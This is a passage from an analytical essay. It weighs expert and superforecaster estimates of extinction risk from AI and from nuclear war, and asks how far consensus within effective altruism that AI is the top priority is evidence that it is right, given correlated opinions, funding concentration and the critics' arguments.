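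Toby Ord ranks AI first in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 from nuclear war, with a total of about one in six from all causes. These are one philosopher's estimates, so they don't show whether anyone else agrees with him.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other relevant subjects, and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

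The organizers needed a way to reward forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk. For dates after 2030, the tournament therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were closest scored best. Participants could also win prizes for good written explanations. Over four stages, they shared their forecasts with a team, tried to persuade each other, and revised their numbers.

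The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table's final medians for AI come from Hadshar's write-up with the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for nuclear war come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. "Experts" means AI experts in the AI column and nuclear experts in the nuclear column.

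| Outcome | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, experts | Nuclear, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 12% | 8% |

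Experts and superforecasters both rated AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction by 2050 and by 2100. The experts' median estimate for catastrophe was also higher for AI by those dates, but superforecasters considered nuclear war more likely to cause a catastrophe at every date, and about twice as likely as AI to cause one this century. Neither group rated AI above nuclear war for either outcome by 2030.

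Superforecasters also put pathogens well below AI as a cause of extinction by 2100, at 0.01% for engineered ones and 0.0018% for natural ones. For catastrophe, the figures were 0.8% and 1%, which together come close to AI's 2.13%. The tournament's funders worried that a long discussion of pathogens could spread dangerous information, so participants never debated them and gave these estimates in a single survey afterward. Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI first for extinction but disagree about what comes second, since Ord considers engineered pandemics far more dangerous than nuclear war and the superforecasters think the opposite.

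The experts' columns only partly meet the test of asking the same people about each hazard, because about 30 AI experts supplied the AI medians and 13 nuclear experts supplied the nuclear ones. Specialists may overestimate the danger they study, or the AI experts may have been more pessimistic in general.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent analysis of the tournament's data, largely avoids this problem by pooling everyone. It covers 163 answers about AI and 161 about nuclear war, so nearly all the same people must have answered both questions. It leaves out answers of exactly zero, seven for AI and ten for nuclear war. The analysis reports risk per year. Converted to the whole period to 2100, its medians are about 1% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, so AI again comes first by a wide margin. A count of how many individuals rated AI above nuclear war would be more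 informative, because medians can hide a large minority with the opposite ranking.

### Why nuclear war leads on one measure and AI on the other

Superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI is about 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe. The equivalent ratio for nuclear war is about 2%. These ratios are only a rough guide, because each divides one median by another, but superforecasters evidently thought humanity was much more likely to survive a nuclear catastrophe than an AI one.

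The forecasters' written arguments help explain their figure for nuclear war. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote Pacific islands or the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets. To kill everyone, the war would probably have to cause a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate. The forecasters disagreed about whether models of nuclear winter are reliable.

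Some participants similarly argued that AI would have little reason to go to the effort of hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that AI might use up resources that people need to survive, or make the planet uninhabitable in pursuit of its goals, in which case living on a remote island wouldn't help much.

Both definitions also leave out some existential risks. If AI took permanent control of the world but left most people alive, that would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the tournament. A broader measure could change the ranking, but including such outcomes would presumably widen AI's lead, since nuclear weapons pose no obvious risk of a takeover.

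### Agreement on order, disagreement on size

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and their median for nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high. Although the groups disagreed about how likely extinction is, in both groups the median for AI was about five times the median for nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Some people seem to think the world is more fragile in general, or to be more willing to write down large numbers. If this multiplies all of someone's estimates by the same number, it doesn't change how that person ranks the risks.

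The institute says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. For extinction risk, this is true in percentage points, since their estimates differed by 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear war, but the ratio between their estimates was nearly the same for both. For the risk of catastrophe, they disagreed more about AI by either measure. The experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters' for AI and twice theirs for nuclear war.

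Group medians understate the disagreement between individuals. In the pooled data, estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37% for AI, and from about one in 140,000 to 4% for nuclear war. These ranges leave out the highest and lowest 5% of nonzero answers. The lowest estimates for AI were below the lowest for nuclear war, so it is quite possible that the firmest skeptics about AI put nuclear war first.

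The exact numbers also depend on how the question is asked. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about a million times lower when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. One of the institute's staff thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, since they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter. The tournament's briefing material on AI may also have influenced the forecasts, since four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were exactly 5%.

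### Why debate changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. This is surprising, because participants had financial incentives to be persuasive and to understand what the other group believed.

Practical problems may be part of the explanation. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement said replies in the written threads could take more than a week, and one had mostly forgotten the question by the time feedback arrived. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Better discussions might have changed more minds, though people with strong views on AI often keep them even in good discussions.

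About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could help explain why the experts were more worried about AI, but it doesn't explain why superforecasters also ranked AI first for extinction.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain some of the gap, but apparently not all of it. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people took this survey.) The experts' median was therefore still six times as high under this assumption. The question Hadshar quotes asked about human extinction without naming a cause, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI, although she treats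 the new answers as estimates of the risk from AI.

### Checking the forecasts against events

The participants gave their final answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what has happened since. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

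The institute's results don't support the conclusion that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters also didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, so the questions may not have been a very good test of skill.

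The participants who were most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so short-term results may never settle which group is right about the rest of the century.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted other participants' answers, may be weak evidence for the skeptics. People with higher scores gave lower estimates of every risk, and the highest-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. But superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so a high score may only mean that someone knows the community well.

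A superforecaster who was surprised by AI's progress could still reasonably raise their estimate of the risk. The 2022 numbers are best read as a record of what people thought before that surprise.

### Wider groups give a different order

For its latest Global Risks Report, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from universities, business, government, international organizations and civil society in 2025. Extreme weather ranked first for severity over the next ten years, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked fifth. The concerns about AI were mostly lost jobs and military misuse.

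The Global Risks Report doesn't discuss human extinction, so its ranking doesn't contradict the tournament's. Someone can expect extreme weather to do more harm than AI by 2035 and still think AI is the likelier cause of extinction by 2100. Even the tournament's participants didn't consider AI the main danger of the next few years. The tournament's questions also didn't cover the chance of extinction or catastrophe from any of the four risks that ranked above AI in the report, so none of those risks could have come first in the tournament.

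The general public's answers have varied widely with the question asked. In the tournament's parallel survey of about 480 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for both nuclear war and AI. But when Rethink Priorities asked members of the public in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. People who consider the two about equally likely may pick the more familiar one when they have to choose. The samples also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the gap.

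### From the size of a risk to the next dollar

The tournament's organizers also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers among catastrophic risks. Participants allocated an extra $10,000 in one question and 100 more researchers in another. In a third, they allocated $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. They answered all three questions before the tournament and again afterwards.

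AI received the largest average share in every case except one. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear war should get more money in total, but saw AI as underfunded and so gave it priority for additional money. This would explain why people who considered a nuclear catastrophe twice as likely as an AI one still gave more of the next $10,000 to AI.

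These answers are better evidence for the next-dollar claim than any ranking of probabilities, but only if the claim is limited to existential and catastrophic risks, because malaria and factory farming weren't on the list. AI could also have the largest average share without most participants putting it first.

The tournament's probabilities can't settle even this narrower version, because they don't show how much of each risk a dollar would remove. Comparing AI with malaria also depends on the absolute size of the risk, which is where the experts and superforecasters disagreed most. Suppose that $1 billion of safety work would remove one two-hundredth of the extinction risk from AI, and that a health programme can save a life for $5,000. (Both figures are invented.) Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today:

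| Extinction risk from AI | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts) | 1.2 million | about $830 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 152,000 | about $6,600 |

A donor who accepts the experts' figure should give to AI safety, and one who accepts the superforecasters' figure should give to the health programme, although both consider AI the largest extinction risk. Under different assumptions about what the $1 billion would achieve, both could choose AI safety or both could choose the health programme. If the second donor also counted future generations, she would probably switch to AI safety without changing her estimate of the risk.

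## If people agree, is that evidence that they are right?

A donor who has no time to study AI risk might reasonably follow the view of informed people, but whether this works depends on how they came to agree. If 1,000 people examined the evidence separately and nearly all reached the same conclusion, she learns a lot from their agreement. She learns only one person's view if the other 999 took that person's word for it.

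The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time among 11 voters, about 84% among 101, and more than 99.9% among 1,001.

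Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach their views independently, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, while mistakes with a shared source don't. A secret ballot keeps voters from influencing each other, but they may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking about the problem. Two effective altruists who have never met may both have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the 80,000 Hours website. If those sources leave out an important objection, both readers may miss it.

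Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are more likely to be right than small ones but can still be wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy loosely puts it, even an enormous group can only be as good as the facts its members share.

### How many independent opinions?

A simple formula shows how much correlation matters when people estimate a number, such as the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose n people's errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. For independent people, it would be σ² divided by the number of people. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as precise:

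effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 people with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective number of independent people is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99.9), or about 10. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 here.

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
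| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Measuring the correlation between opinions about AI risk would require knowing how wrong each person is. Nobody has done this, so the figure of 10 is only an illustration.

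The effective number describes the precision of an average. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that it can mislead about majority votes. Suppose 1,001 people are each right 55% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that they all copy one leader, and they otherwise judge independently, the correlation between any two is about 0.1, and the majority is right about 95% of the time.

Now suppose they all rely on the same body of evidence, which has a 65% chance of being good and a 35% chance of being misleading. Each person is right two times in three if the evidence is good, and one time in three if it is misleading. Each is still right 55% of the time overall and the correlation is still about 0.1, but the majority is right only 65% of the time, hardly better than the majority of 11 independent voters. So if effective altruists are wrong about AI, a blind spot in what they all read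 is a more worrying explanation than an occasional rush to follow a leader.

### When agreement rests on knowledge

The philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, offers a test that doesn't require measuring correlations. He argues that agreement is evidence for a view only if knowledge is the best explanation of why people agree. They might instead agree by luck, because something misled them all, or because they had other reasons to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists drafted a joint statement on radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

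According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation for agreement when the people who agree share standards of evidence and basic concepts (social calibration), when varied kinds of evidence all seem to support the same conclusion (apparent consilience of evidence), and when the group is socially diverse. He treats each condition as a matter of degree.

The test requires very wide agreement, though not unanimity. Members of the movement don't agree widely enough on putting AI first for there to be much agreement to explain. The test is more useful for narrower groups, such as the leaders who strongly favored AI in 2023, and for narrower claims, such as that AI is the most likely cause of human extinction.

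Effective altruists partly meet the condition of social calibration. Many use the same framework for comparing causes, and many think in terms of expected value, but they don't always mean the same thing by "AI is the top priority". Miller illustrates this problem with a 1994 United Nations conference on population, where countries could agree partly because each was free to interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" in its own way. Surveys are especially vulnerable because respondents answer for their own reasons and pollsters rarely check that everyone understood the question the same way.

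The evidence about AI risk includes philosophical arguments about how goal-directed systems behave, experts' probability estimates, forecasting tournaments and measurements of AI progress. These sources overlap, since some people give probabilities because they have read the philosophical arguments. Agreement among them is strongest on ranking AI as the likeliest cause of extinction, as both experts and superforecasters did in 2022. It is weaker on the size of the risk, about which the two groups disagreed widely, and there is little evidence of any kind about how much an extra dollar of safety work achieves.

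Several unrelated pressures can also push people towards the same mistake. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but the usual cause was bacteria. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, standard physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies had more to gain from selling antacids indefinitely than from selling a single course of antibiotics. These pressures were independent, so agreement among people with different motives is not enough by itself to show that they are right.

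Miller shows why diversity matters separately by imagining that many kinds of study all find passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies turn out to have funded every one. The evidence seemed consilient, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. He would want the same conclusion from researchers with different financial ties, and from both smokers and nonsmokers.

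The movement does worst on this condition. When respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had to choose one broad cause, men leaned towards the long-term future, while women chose global poverty more often than any other option. Highly engaged members, who favor AI most, often share employers, funders and friends. AI researchers and superforecasters add some diversity, but mainly on the size of the risk, because most surveys of them haven't covered how AI compares with poverty or animal welfare.

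If the view about AI failed Miller's test, its supporters' agreement would give an outsider no reason to believe it beyond their arguments for it. Those arguments might still be good, and the view might still be true.

### Deference and funding

Leaders invited to the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum rated how much their organization ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for deference to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Answers about Open Philanthropy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

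This question was about organizations' priorities, which can differ from their leaders' beliefs. A director who privately prefers animal welfare might still run AI programs because Open Philanthropy will pay for them. If many organizations follow one funder, a count of those that prioritize AI partly counts that funder's opinion repeatedly. Several invitees also worked at Open Philanthropy, and their answers may have raised the average.

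Suppose that 10 of 40 leaders study the question for themselves, and seven of them favor AI as the top priority. The other 30 follow a funder that also favors AI. The leaders then favor AI by 37 to 3, which looks nearly unanimous. But that count reflects only 11 judgments, including the funder's, and those split 8 to 3.

The 30 followers may be acting sensibly, since someone with a week to spare will often do better by trusting a specialist than by trusting a first impression. But an outsider shouldn't count the specialist and everyone who trusted the specialist as separate evidence. According to the 2024 EA Survey, people who rate AI as a high priority tend to reject deference to mainstream experts, but they could still be deferring to each other.

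Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the work that brings people into effective altruism. It supplied about 63% of the roughly $290 million in known grants for building the movement from 2012 to June 2023. Its longtermist team alone supplied about half of the total, while its global health and wellbeing team, which began making such grants much later, supplied less than 3%. These shares are approximate, and the total omits some private donors and includes only part of the money that went to organizations like GiveWell, which helped the movement grow although that wasn't their main aim.

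Other funders were less independent than they looked. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80% of the money for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports local groups and similar projects. Most of the fund's managers worked for organizations that relied on Open Philanthropy for over 70% of their budgets.

A funder can influence opinion without pressing anyone to change their mind. If it thinks AI matters most, it will tend to support organizers who agree, and those organizers decide which speakers to invite and which books to give away. The parallel with tobacco is limited, because cigarette companies profited from one answer, whereas Open Philanthropy had no obvious financial interest in AI being dangerous. But people whose salaries depend on its grants have something to lose by disagreeing with it.

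Money also can't explain how concern about AI began. Open Philanthropy started funding organizations that explicitly promote effective altruism in September 2016, two years after the movement's first survey had already shown support for work on AI risk.

### Who changes cause

Highly engaged members rate AI higher than other members do. Involvement may have persuaded them, or people who already cared about AI may have become more involved. The best available evidence is from 2019, when Rethink Charity asked EA Survey respondents whether they had prioritized a different cause when they first joined.

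Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% had changed which cause they prioritized. Among those who named their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. When they had to choose one broad area, 53% of the people who had changed chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The published figures imply that about 32% of those who had never changed did the same.

Of the respondents who chose the long-term future, 45% had not changed cause since joining, compared with 84% of those who chose global poverty. So the movement seems to have attracted people who already cared about the long-term future and converted others in roughly equal numbers. The proportions could be different for AI, which was only one part of the long-term category. Among people who had started with global poverty, AI was the most common top priority by 2019, but far fewer than half had moved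 to it.

Rethink Charity also found that highly engaged respondents were more likely to have changed cause. Reading and discussion may have changed their minds. Or people who adopted the prevailing view may have found it easier to get jobs and make friends in the movement, and so became more engaged. Social pressure would produce the same pattern. The survey relied on people's memories and missed everyone who had left, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could do so by asking newcomers for their priorities before their first course or conference, then following all of them for several years, including those who drop out.

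### The critics' case

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, is the best-known criticism of how people study existential risk. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had tied the subject to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism with transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare. On this approach, failing to reach a technologically advanced future can count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't want that future would list different catastrophes, so values influence the results before anyone estimates a probability. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from its ethics, use more varied methods and give the public more say.

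In a Forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately worried people would lose funding for criticizing central figures in effective altruism. If such worries are common, some objections never get written down. Everyone in the movement could then weigh the published arguments carefully and honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion. This is the most serious form of the criticism, because examining those arguments more closely wouldn't reveal the problem.

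A more diverse field could raise its estimates of the risk from AI as easily as lower them, so the field's lack of diversity doesn't show that the risk is small. Cremer and Kemp's argument is also partly about fairness, since people may deserve a say in decisions that affect their survival even if consulting them doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged particular steps in the reasoning. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that a high level of risk can be a reason to put *less* value on reducing it. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that the risk of extinction is r in each one. Work that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. If humanity does survive, it can expect 1 ÷ r centuries in total, including this one. The value of the work is therefore:

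(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of removing a given share of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Removing 1% of it is worth 1% of a century, whether the risk is 2% or 20%, and even removing all of it is worth only one century.

Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but one in 10,000 in every later century. If humanity survived this century, it could then expect to last about 10,000 more, so removing 1% of this century's risk would be worth 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 20 centuries. That is 2,000 times as much as before. Thorstad argues that longtermists need an assumption like this and haven't given good enough reasons for it. So people who all put the current risk at 20% may agree on very little of what the longtermist argument requires. But his objection is much weaker against someone who wants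 to prevent an AI catastrophe for the sake of people alive today.

### What the replies support

Supporters of prioritizing AI reply that the arguments persuaded them. The 2019 survey is consistent with this, since many respondents had given up the cause they first cared about. That also counts against the idea that the movement merely attracts people who already agree. But the survey didn't ask what had changed their minds, and people aren't always good judges of that. Even if arguments persuaded them, members may have heard the case for AI more often, and from more impressive people, than the case against.

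A skeptic's change of mind is stronger evidence than a believer's continued conviction, because the skeptic didn't enter the field out of concern about AI. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, for example, Alexander Berger writes that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had half expected progress to slow, and each time it continued. He also warns that expecting recent trends to continue can drive bubbles.

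Berger is one person, and he had spent years alongside colleagues who worked on AI risk, so his judgment isn't independent of theirs. By his account, he also mainly misjudged the speed of progress, and participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament made the same mistake. Both cases are reasons to listen to the people who predicted fast progress when they predict what AI will be able to do next. They are weaker reasons to trust the same people about extinction, because participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

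Anyone who argues from fast progress to the next-dollar claim also has to show that advanced AI would be dangerous, that safety work can reduce the danger, and that this work does more good per dollar than other causes. Faster progress makes the problem more urgent, but it could also leave less time for research and attract money from other donors, which would weaken the last two points.

Another part of Coefficient Giving's letter is more relevant to what an additional donation would achieve. Berger reports that in early 2025 his staff concluded that more capable AI systems had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that the main shortage had shifted from useful research approaches to funding and talent. If they are right, extra money should achieve more than it used to. But this is a funder's assessment of its own field, and it doesn't show that AI safety now does more good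 per dollar than preventing malaria.

### Facts and values

Condorcet's theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 has such an answer, even though nobody knows it yet. Whether AI should be the top priority depends partly on how much animals and future people matter, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theorem doesn't require universal moral truths. A standard that a society had already settled on could be enough. But voters can't be right or wrong about the "top priority" until someone specifies the standard.

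Even if there are correct answers about values, it isn't clear who is more likely than chance to find them. Technical knowledge of AI doesn't help much. Moral philosophers may be better at spotting inconsistencies, but they have long argued about such questions without settling them.

People also join movements, and groups within them, partly because of their values. In the 2019 survey, the odds of giving animal welfare a higher rating were about seven times as high for vegetarians and vegans as for other respondents. Many of them presumably gave up meat because they already cared about animals, so an outsider can learn very little about how much animals matter from their agreement. For the same reason, agreement among longtermists that future people matter is weak evidence for longtermism.

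Agreement between people with different values can be more informative. If one person cares only about people alive today, another cares mainly about future generations, and both put AI first, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is right about ethics. But their factual reasons still have to be compatible. If one expects AGI in five years and the other in 50, at least one of them must be wrong, even though both would name AI as the top priority in a survey.
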